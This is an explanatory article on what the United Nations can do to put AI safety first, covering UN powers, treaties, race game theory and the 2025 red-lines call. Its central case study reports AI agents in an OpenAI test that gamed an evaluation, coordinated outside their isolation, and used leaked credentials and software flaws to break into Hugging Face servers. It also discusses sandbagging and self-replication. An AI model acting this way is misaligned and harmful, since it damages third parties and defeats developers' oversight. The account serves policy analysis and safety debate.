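# Calls for the United Nations to Put the Safety of Humanity First in AI

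## What the United Nations can and cannot do about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines that can do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or planning. In recent years scientists, campaigners, heads of government and UN officials have asked for an international policy on AI that puts the safety of humanity ahead of speed, profit and national advantage. Some want a short list of forbidden uses, while others want states to hold a monopoly over the most advanced systems.

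The United Nations, an organisation of 193 states, does not train AI models (the trained programs at the core of AI systems) and cannot pass laws for the companies that do. Nighat Dad, who has served on a UN expert body on AI, told Stokel-Walker for *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. Governments can use the UN to agree on rules and, through its Security Council, to impose some of them. A rule's effectiveness depends heavily on the legal form governments choose for it.

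### Four terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The versions that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had in mind when he briefed the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) no longer qualify, because newer models are more capable. A rule about "frontier AI" will therefore cover different systems from year to year unless its drafters define the term by a fixed measure.

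*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An example would be a single system that did better than the leading specialists in physics, law, medicine and military planning. A program that can only play chess would not qualify, even if it beat every grandmaster. There is no agreed legal definition, and experts disagree about how such a system would behave. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) that superintelligent systems would probably come within a decade or two and would "do our bidding and remain under our control". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was far less sure in 2023, when he told the Council that nobody had yet given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind and that finding one might take decades.

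*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. If engineers order a system to stop but copies it has placed on other companies' servers keep running, the engineers have lost control, even if the copies do no damage.

A *safety-first policy* puts protecting humanity from catastrophe ahead of the other aims of AI development. For example, a government following such a policy would hold back a model that gives usable help with making a dangerous virus, even if a foreign competitor would then reach the market first. Most governments that have spoken in the Security Council asked for something weaker. In 2023 China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called safety "the bottom line" and wanted humankind to keep the ability to press a pause button, but in December 2024 his successor, Fu Cong, asked for equal attention to security and development. The American delegate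 in 2023 spoke of balancing benefits and risks. Unlike a safety-first policy, a balancing approach allows a large enough economic gain to justify some added danger of catastrophe.

### General Assembly resolutions

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, none has a veto, and any of them can propose a resolution. Under Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, a recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, or 129 votes if all 193 members vote. Many other questions need only a simple majority.

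Articles 10, 11 and 14 of the UN Charter allow the General Assembly only to discuss and recommend, so a resolution on AI does not legally bind any government or company. If a question of peace and security calls for action, the Assembly must refer it to the Security Council. While the Council is dealing with a dispute, the Assembly may not make a recommendation on it unless the Council asks for one.

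The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN's own affairs. It can set up subsidiary bodies, and it approves the UN budget, which members must pay for in shares the Assembly sets. It can therefore create and fund a panel of scientists or a regular conference on AI without a treaty, and no single state can block it. But the Assembly cannot give such a body more authority over states than it has itself.

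In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus. The United States introduced resolution 78/265, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China introduced resolution 78/311, on helping poorer countries build up their own skills and equipment. Both rivals won the support of the whole membership, which suggests that a yes vote commits a country to little, at least in law. At the UN Security Council that December, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, pointed out that the American resolution referred to a "non-discriminatory business environment", yet the United States had just blacklisted four more Russian technology companies. Whether or not his complaint was justified, the resolution gave Russia no remedy.

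### Security Council decisions

The Security Council can give orders to states. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, including members that were not on the Council when it voted. The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

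A substantive decision of the Security Council needs nine votes in favour and no veto, which is a vote against by a permanent member. An abstention does not block a text, according to the United Nations' *Voting System*, so a permanent member can let through a resolution it dislikes. In 2020 the Council adopted resolution 2504 with only one of the five permanent members in favour, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* in The Procedure of the UN Security Council. Seven members can also stop a text without a veto by withholding their votes.

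The Security Council would use Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter to make a binding rule on AI. It would first have to determine, under Article 39, that a threat to the peace exists. It could then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as interrupting trade, transport and communications. That list is open-ended, so banning the sale of AI chips to a state or cutting its data centres off from foreign networks would appear to fit. If such measures fail or would plainly be inadequate, Article 42 allows a blockade or other military action, with forces that member states supply.

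The Security Council has been divided over whether AI is a threat to the peace since its first meeting on the subject, in July 2023. At that meeting, Russia's delegate called the connection "somewhat artificial". Brazil's thought it premature to treat a mostly civilian technology primarily as a security matter, and he preferred the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. Ghana's delegate added that limiting the technology would be difficult without a global consensus. Antony Blinken, the American Secretary of State, argued for a Council role when he chaired the December 2024 meeting, a month before the Biden administration left office. He said the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, and should now help to set, update "and eventually enforce" international norms on AI. Under the Charter, the Council itself decides whether something is a threat to the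 peace, so Russia can veto such a finding.

A further difficulty, probably the most serious one for AI, is that a permanent member of the Security Council can veto measures against itself under Chapter VII of the Charter. A party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, but Chapter VII has no such requirement. Switzerland's delegate observed in 2024 that countries at the forefront of AI sit on the Council, and the Council could not enforce a rule against the United States or China unless that state acquiesced. Changing the voting system would require amending the Charter, which also needs the approval of all five permanent members, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Security Council* explains.

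Still, the Security Council has made general rules about dangerous technology before. On 28 April 2004 it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires all states to refuse support to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce laws against such efforts. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) contrasted this route with treaty-making, which is usually slow, but noted that the resolution did not authorise force and would depend on a monitoring committee and on the states that supported it. Even so, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, the permanent members argued over an American draft among themselves for months before the elected members could join in. Inter Press Service's *Gaps Remain in U.N. WMD Resolution* (2014) found that a decade later some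 governments were still not reporting to the committee, because the format was complex and their capacity small.

### Treaties

A treaty binds only the states that formally consent to it by ratifying it. Its negotiators can include whatever duties, inspections and penalties they agree on, but a state that dislikes the result can stay out. In July 2023, Mozambique's delegate proposed that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use.

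The consequences of breaching a treaty depend on its text, and some treaties provide for little. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 190 parties, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, from a UN regional disarmament centre, summarises Article I as an undertaking never under any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. But the Convention has no formal verification regime through which states can check that others comply. NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, lists voluntary confidence-building measures in its place.

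UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office, explains that a party that suspects another of cheating can consult it and, under Article VI, can ask the Security Council to investigate. The one complaint on record came from Russia in 2022, over laboratories in Ukraine. doc.surf's *Biological Weapons Convention*, an encyclopaedia-style entry, describes the allegation as debunked. The Council has never used its power to investigate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. Complaints are also subject to the veto of the Council's permanent members, which included the Soviet Union when it ran an offensive biological weapons programme in violation of the Convention.

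### Agencies

States can found an agency by treaty, with its own staff, budget and standing task. At the July 2023 meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI and named three rather different bodies as inspirations. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for air travel. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research and has no power over any state. An AI panel modelled on the climate panel would not need a treaty, but an AI inspectorate would, because a government does not have to admit inspectors unless it has agreed to or the Security Council has ordered it to.

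An agency's rules bind the states that join it. When a member breaks them, the agency can report the breach and, if its founding treaty allows it, suspend the member's benefits or refer the case to the Security Council. In 2023, Russia's delegate opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI".

AI inspectors would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors. Guterres pointed out that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace, and that private companies lead the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. Clark added at the same meeting that governments had no standards yet for testing frontier systems, and an agency would need a way to measure a model's safety before it could certify the model as safe.

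### One ban in four legal forms

At the 2023 meeting, Clark also warned that a system that helps people understand biology may help them build a biological weapon, and Albania's ambassador listed the design of advanced biological weapons among the possible misuses of AI. Suppose a rule banned anyone from using AI to design a biological weapon and required every state to prevent this on its territory. Suppose also that a company sells access to a model, a terrorist group uses it to design a pathogen, and the company's home government had been warned but did nothing.

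A government that breaks a rule in a General Assembly resolution has ignored a recommendation. Other states can criticise it, pass a second resolution, or draw the Security Council's attention to the danger, but the resolution gives them no legal claim against it. An advantage of a resolution is that they can adopt it even if that government objects.

A Chapter VII decision would put the government in breach of a duty, even if it was not on the Council and had opposed the rule. Resolution 1540 already covers part of the case, since it requires states to have laws against non-state actors making biological weapons, whatever tools they use. A new decision could add duties specific to AI, such as requiring states to make developers test their models for the ability to help make such weapons before release. The Council could respond to a breach with sanctions, but it very likely would not if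 the company's home state were one of the five permanent members or under the protection of one.

A treaty binds only the governments that have ratified it. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop biological weapons and does not mention the method, so a party that used AI to develop them would seem to violate the existing treaty. A company that lets a customer misuse a model is a harder case, and a new treaty could specify what a government must do about it.

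An agency would raise the chance that someone discovers the company's negligence. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes a dedicated body to assess compliance and analyse data, with off-site surveillance, proportionate on-site measures and an appeals process for states that contest a finding. An equivalent for AI might examine the company's tests and records of use, and could catch the negligence before the group had its pathogen. Governments or the Security Council would still have to impose any serious penalty.

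### Chronology, 2023 to 2025

The dates come from the Council's records and from Stokel-Walker.

- **18 July 2023:** The Security Council holds its first meeting on AI.
- **Later in 2023:** Guterres convenes the High-level Advisory Body on AI.
- **2024:** The General Assembly adopts resolutions 78/265 and 78/311.
- **September 2024:** The advisory body publishes its final report, and the member states adopt the Global Digital Compact.
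- **19 December 2024:** The Security Council meets on AI under Blinken's chairmanship.
- **August 2025:** The General Assembly establishes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

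## The argument for putting the safety of humanity first

The usual argument for a safety-first policy has four premises. First, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for everyone. Second, competition pushes developers to accept more risk than they would if they decided together. Third, the harm would cross borders. Fourth, governments therefore need a common rule, and the UN is the body with universal membership. Someone can accept the first three premises and still want governments to make the rule outside the UN. Without the danger of a catastrophe, though, the rest of the argument has little force.

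### Could AI cause a catastrophe?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons and that models could improve faster than their developers' ability to control them, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

Much of the support for such warnings is expert opinion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome such as a permanent loss of human control. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams. These experts know the technology, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check their judgements against.

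Some doubters deny the danger outright. President Donald Trump called it "a HOAX" in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Others distrust the people giving the warnings. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would burden new companies and protect established ones such as Anthropic. Even the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, which supports a strong UN role, concedes that "apocalyptic claims remain unproven".

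A financial motive is a good reason to check a warning, but it doesn't make the warning false. Proof is too high a standard, because even a small chance that AI will kill everyone would justify costly precautions. Still, there must be some evidence of that chance, or anyone could demand a halt to any technology by imagining a disaster. In 2026 the advocates' main evidence was a cyberattack that no human had ordered.

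### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. It ran many copies of the models as agents, which are AI programs that plan and act on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet.

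The agents could install software from a shared internal store, and some began to leave messages there for other agents. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

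OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the group. On 11 July agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by the next day they had administrator-level access to several clusters. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days in its own timeline, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

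The agents were trying to pass a test. Of the tasks they discussed on their message board, 93% (198 tasks) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI put more weight on the search for solutions. OpenAI's scorer didn't check the method, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

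The agents' written reasoning is more worrying than their motive. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it now had permission. Human oversight was also poor. An OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

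Some evidence supports a milder reading of the incident. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers, and it later found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. OpenAI could also still shut the agents down once it noticed them, so the incident was not a full loss of control, although nobody at OpenAI noticed them for days.

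METR's inquiry had limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and they relied on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read much of the material. But OpenAI's own account, which the company had good reason to soften, agrees with METR's on the main events. The American Conservative's objection that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic is therefore a weak reason to doubt these findings.

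OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the damage was minimal. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a forecast, and even damage on that scale would fall far short of ending humanity. The attack is strong evidence that AI agents can do serious harm that nobody ordered, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

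### Why competitors take more risk than they want

Self-interest may not be enough to keep a developer careful, even though it would suffer in a global catastrophe along with everyone else. A simple game between two states, with invented numbers, shows why.

Each of two states decides whether to race towards more advanced AI or to hold back. A state gets 10 points if it leads, 5 if the two stay level and 0 if it falls behind. Each state loses 100 points in a catastrophe, no matter who causes it. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both hold back, 5% if one races and 8% if both race. A state's expected result is its 10, 5 or 0 points minus 100 times the chance of a catastrophe.

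| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | A: 5 − 2 = 3; B: 5 − 2 = 3 | A: 0 − 5 = −5; B: 10 − 5 = 5 |
| **State A races** | A: 10 − 5 = 5; B: 0 − 5 = −5 | A: 5 − 8 = −3; B: 5 − 8 = −3 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets −3 by racing and −5 by holding back. So A does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get −3 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

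A common rule could give both states a reason to hold back. Racing earns each state 2 points more than restraint, whatever the other does, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 2 points would make restraint the better choice. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 4 points. A rule that made the leader share the prize, giving 3 of its 10 points to the other state, would also make restraint the better choice for both.

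The result also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If each state loses 200 points in a catastrophe instead of 100, each now gets 1 when both hold back. A state that races alone gets 0 and leaves the other with −10, and if both race, each gets −11. Restraint is now the best choice for A whether B holds back (1 against 0) or races (−10 against −11). Restraint becomes the best choice once the loss exceeds about 167 points. Neither state then needs a penalty to hold back, so a risk assessment that both governments trusted might achieve more than a threat of sanctions.

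Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, one state may be ahead of the other, and neither is sure that superintelligence is possible. Pausing is in each state's interest once the harm from losing control is large enough compared with the benefit of winning. In some cases, however, the leading state pauses while the trailing state keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

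*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if the other also holds back but prefers to race if the other races. The invented game becomes a trust dilemma if the cost stays at 200 but the chance of catastrophe when both race is 7% rather than 8%. Holding back is still better if the other state holds back (1 against 0), but racing is now better if the other state races (−9 against −10). States in this position need assurance about each other more than they need penalties. That would be fortunate, because the same paper doubts that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when states think their survival is at stake.

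Tan (2025) is much less hopeful in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, the race has already started, the loser gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe hurts a state just as much if it waits as if it races. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect the decision. Suppose one racer is enough to create the full 8% risk, and B is already racing. If a catastrophe would take 100 points from A, A can expect −8 by holding back and −3 by racing. If it would take 200, A can expect −16 by holding back and −11 by racing. Racing is 5 points better in both cases, and the gap is the same for a catastrophe of any size.

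Before anyone races, restraint would still be the better choice in this version (3 against 2 at a cost of 100). Tan uses the same distinction to explain why Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modelled the choice before a race begins, found that a high enough cost could make restraint stable. The main question is whether a second racer adds to the danger. It probably does if each hurried developer is another chance for something to go wrong, but it adds little if the first superintelligence determines the outcome. If Tan is right, fear alone will not stop a race that is under way, and governments would have to change the rewards.

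Whether states choose restraint depends as much on how they see the benefits of leading in AI as on how they see the danger. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". If leading were worth 20 points in the invented game and staying level were worth 10, restraint would be the best choice only if the loss exceeded about 333 points. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see the danger as serious, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But governments make this decision, so voters' fears affect it only as far as leaders respond to them.

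### Is the race a choice?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described the companies as trapped in a race, according to Common Dreams. He argued that even developers who worry about the technology are afraid to slow down because competitors could get ahead.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, rejected this excuse when he briefed the Security Council later that month. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), he said that the race "is not a law of nature" but "the product of choices" that the companies had made. He told the Council that the companies could slow down, which they had promised to do if possible.

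Both men have a point. Nothing forces a company to start a training run, and OpenAI paused part of its training after the attack, "at significant cost" to its research. Some work was already resuming by late August, though. But in the game, a player who holds back alone can end up worse off while reducing the danger only slightly. Bengio seems to accept this, since he added that "we shouldn't count on" the companies to slow down. He asked for licences and compulsory liability insurance, which would change what the companies gain by racing.

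Tan's model gives some support for liability. Liability would have to reach twice the loss that one player suffers, because the catastrophe hits both players. Tan concedes that nobody could enforce liability after an extinction, but argues that the prospect of it could still deter unsafe releases. Insurance has the further advantage that a company pays for it in advance.

Amodei has hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, but in his September essay he also asks for coordination and regulation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse the call to slow down and said that every AI company must ensure its own technology is safe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Bengio that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but objects to the industry regulating itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing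 to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. This is a reason for governments to write the rules, and it does not weaken the case for having them.

### Why a common rule, and why the UN?

National law can deal with much of the harm from AI. A government can fine a company on its territory, switch off a data centre or require tests before a release. Secretary-General Guterres called national action "essential" in September 2026. But a government cannot inspect a foreign developer without the consent of the developer's home state, and a botnet or an engineered virus from abroad could reach a country however well it regulates its own companies.

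The invented game also leaves out most of the world. A third state with no advanced AI industry has no prize to win, but it would also lose 100 points in a catastrophe, so it expects to lose 2 points if the two leading states hold back and 8 if they race. It can change the outcome only by persuading them. The Mail & Guardian makes this point about Africa, where most countries use frontier models that others produce and may suffer a disproportionate share of the harm. Universal membership gives such countries a say in a risk that others impose on them.

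However, a rule that needs the agreement of 193 states may come too late or demand too little, and the Security Council cannot force one on its permanent members. According to an article in IPS Journal, governments have moved faster through bodies built for a single task, such as the International Energy Agency, created after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. The few states that host the leading AI developers could start on their own.

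Guterres partly agrees. He wants the countries with the most advanced AI to make contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails, and he wants "everybody on board" at a later summit. That order makes sense because the first agreement has to include the United States and China. A rule without them would leave the main competitors unconstrained. The UN could help extend the rule to other states, where unsafe development might otherwise move. So the argument for a common rule is stronger than the argument that negotiations must start at the UN.

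### What "top priority" could mean

People who call safety the top priority can mean different things, and the differences become clear when safety conflicts with something valuable. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is even partly right, delaying AI will mean that people die of diseases it could have cured.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a medical model would save 2 million lives, but that releasing it carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. That risk amounts to an average of 800,000 deaths.

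On an absolute reading, safety always outweighs other goals. A regulator would refuse the model even if the risk were one in a billion, a standard that would rule out almost any powerful technology. The same reading could also require the regulator to release the model, if the model could stop a pandemic that threatened everyone and refusing it would raise the total risk of catastrophe.

Another reading treats safety as a minimum that nobody may trade away. Suppose that governments accept a risk of at most 1 in 100,000. The medical model is ten times too dangerous, so its developers may not release it, however many lives it would save. Once they bring the risk down to the limit, they may release it, and the benefits count in full. Bengio's proposal is similar. He wants developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy, and he compares AI with medicine, aviation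 and nuclear energy. The main weakness of this approach is that nobody can yet tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 in an AI model. Regulators would have to test for particular dangerous abilities instead, and such tests can miss some dangers.

On the weakest reading, putting safety first only means giving it heavy weight. If a regulator counts each expected death from the catastrophe twice, the total is 1.6 million, fewer than the 2 million lives saved, so it approves the model. If it counts each one three times, the total is 2.4 million and it refuses. The decision depends on the weight, and a government that fears a foreign competitor has a reason to choose a low one. Amodei's aim of "building AI at a balanced rate" seems closest to this reading.

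A strict minimum standard of safety is probably the most defensible safety-first policy. Unlike an absolute ban, it would allow useful systems, and it would make no exceptions for profit, however large. But governments would still have to agree on where to set the standard and who checks that it is met.

### Should present harms come first?

Many critics of the safety-first argument accept that advanced AI may be dangerous, but object that focusing on a possible catastrophe takes attention away from harms people already suffer. The article in IPS Journal criticises the Security Council's September briefing for leaving out the social, economic and labour effects of AI, such as algorithmic discrimination, damage to young people's mental health and violence against women online. Apart from member states' delegates, no women spoke, nor did anyone from civil society or the Global South (poorer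 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America).

Part of the complaint is about the Security Council, whose mandate is peace and security. The same complaint is harder to make against the UN as a whole, because its scientific panel's preliminary report of July 2026 warned about users' mental health, social and economic effects, and the difficulty of controlling the technology.

The two causes also need some of the same rules. Independent evaluators, incident reports and legal liability could expose a model that discriminates against job applicants as well as one that helps make a virus. The IPS Journal article supports an international body for frontier AI and asks that the body's evaluations consider the effects on people. But diplomats have limited time, and an inspectorate that tests only for catastrophic abilities would not help someone who loses a job to AI.

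Poverty raises a more difficult objection, because a safety-first policy could delay AI systems that would help poor countries. Guterres asked the Security Council in September 2025 to help close the gap in AI capacity between countries through training, reliable infrastructure and fair access, according to the United Nations. A government whose citizens die for lack of doctors would see a delay to a medical AI model as a present harm.

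The usual reply is that a catastrophe would kill the poor too, and would be irreversible. That is a good reason to withhold models above the safety limit, but not the many medical and educational systems that pose no such danger. Poor countries could reasonably ask for access to those systems in return for supporting the limit.

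## The 2025 call for international prohibitions on dangerous AI

Prohibiting a few things that hardly anyone defends is the least demanding way to put safety first. On 22 September 2025, during the General Assembly's high-level week, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition for such prohibitions. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states agree to prohibit under all circumstances.

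The Future Society, the University of California's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, coordinated the call, according to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια για την αποτροπή κινδύνων από την ΤΝ* (2025). More than 200 people had signed it at the launch, and by July 2026 more than 300 people and more than 90 organisations had. The signatories include Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

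Some signatories work for leading AI companies, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. Others are prominent Chinese scientists, and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. But the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign at the launch, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The campaign also counts 11 former heads of state and ministers among its signatories, but their signatures do not bind any government.

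### A call without a list

The call urges governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. It warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and a loss of human control, but it doesn't say what governments should prohibit.

The ten examples are in the FAQ on the campaign's website. Six concern uses of AI: launching nuclear weapons, killing people without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, posing as a human, abusing or manipulating children, and manipulating whole populations with superhuman persuasion. Four concern the behaviour of AI systems: attacking critical infrastructure, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, copying or improving themselves without permission, and continuing to run when people have lost control of them. InfoCom's account of the launch lists all but the ones on children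 and persuasion. The organisers probably added those two because both subjects came up at workshops they held after the launch.

The FAQ says the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line, because the definitions must come from talks between scientists and diplomats. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, wrote more bluntly in an online discussion that naming a specific red line in the text would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project", and that even the core team was unsure about the wording. Someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons may not want to ban self-improving AI, so each added red line could have reduced the number of signatures. Without a list, though, a government cannot tell which prohibition the 300 signatories would support.

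A smaller group had already agreed on a list of prohibitions. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and other countries, published a *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. According to Transformer, the statement called for bans on autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and "sandbagging", in which a system hides its abilities during a test. Many of its signatories also signed the 2025 call.

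### Uses and behaviours

Prohibitions can limit how people use an AI system or how the system itself behaves, even when a user asks it to behave otherwise. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) illustrates a limit on behaviour with the example of an AI agent that must not spy on people through webcams, even if this would help with a legitimate request.

The same harm can fall under both a rule on how people use AI and a rule on how developers build it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that governments forbid people to use AI for mass surveillance in public spaces and that developers build systems that cannot carry out such surveillance. If a police force used AI for this purpose, it would break the first rule, and the developer that sold it the system would break the second.

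A government can usually enforce a ban on a use of AI by punishing offenders afterwards. For a ban on an AI behaviour, the World Economic Forum paper also proposes requirements that developers must meet before release, such as licensing and a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. Punishment comes too late if the harm is irreversible, and there may be no one who intended it. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, no person told the agents to break in, so a ban on using AI for cyberattacks would have been hard to apply. A ban on AI systems breaking into computers would have covered the attack, and OpenAI would have been accountable for the breach.

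### A prohibited use: launching nuclear weapons

This ban has unusually wide support. The leaders of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Guterres told the Security Council the same in November 2026 and called the possible integration of AI into nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

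The FAQ's version would forbid states to hand over "nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI. The ban on handing over launch authority is fairly easy to make precise. A rule could require every launch to be ordered by a named person over a channel that no AI system can use. Drafters would also have to decide which command-and-control decisions are critical. These might include choosing targets and judging whether a radar signal is an attack.

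Suppose an AI early-warning system reports 200 incoming missiles and recommends a counter-strike, and a president has ten minutes to respond. A human gives the order, so the state has followed the rule on launch authority, but the president can do little except trust the machine. A stricter rule could require a second warning from a source that uses no AI. A system that retaliates automatically if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the government is another hard case, because it could be too simple to count as AI and still be just as dangerous.

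Checking that states comply would be very difficult. Nuclear powers keep their command systems secret, partly because an inspector who understood one could help an enemy disable it. A state could also change the software the day after an inspection. Rivals could describe their procedures to each other or demonstrate them to visiting officers, which would build some trust but prove little. The ban could still work reasonably well, because leaders have their own reasons not to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons.

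### A prohibited behaviour: copying itself without permission

The OECD post describes self-replication as easier to define than power-seeking because it involves identifiable actions. Self-replication can be confirmed by checking whether a copy exists, while an agent that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless task might be seeking power or just doing its job.

The wording of the prohibition affects which systems it covers. The FAQ would prohibit systems "capable of" replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation. The World Economic Forum's version would prohibit systems from copying themselves autonomously. A model that could copy itself but never does would break the first rule and comply with the second. The ability is easier to test for, because examiners can tell a model to copy itself and watch what happens. But self-replication draws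 on ordinary programming skills, such as copying files and renting servers, so a ban on the ability could also prohibit many useful models. The FAQ cites a 2024 forecast in which the median expert expected AI to be able to spread across the internet on its own by 2027.

A rule would also have to define a copy. Developers often run many copies of a model at once, and an agent may start several more on its developer's servers to divide up a job. The clearest violation would be for an agent to move the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, to an outside computer, where the developer cannot shut it down. Authorisation needs a definition too. If an engineer tells an agent to use whatever resources it needs, it is unclear whether she has permitted copies. A company that approves a year of automated research on its next model might claim that this approval covers every improvement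 the system makes.

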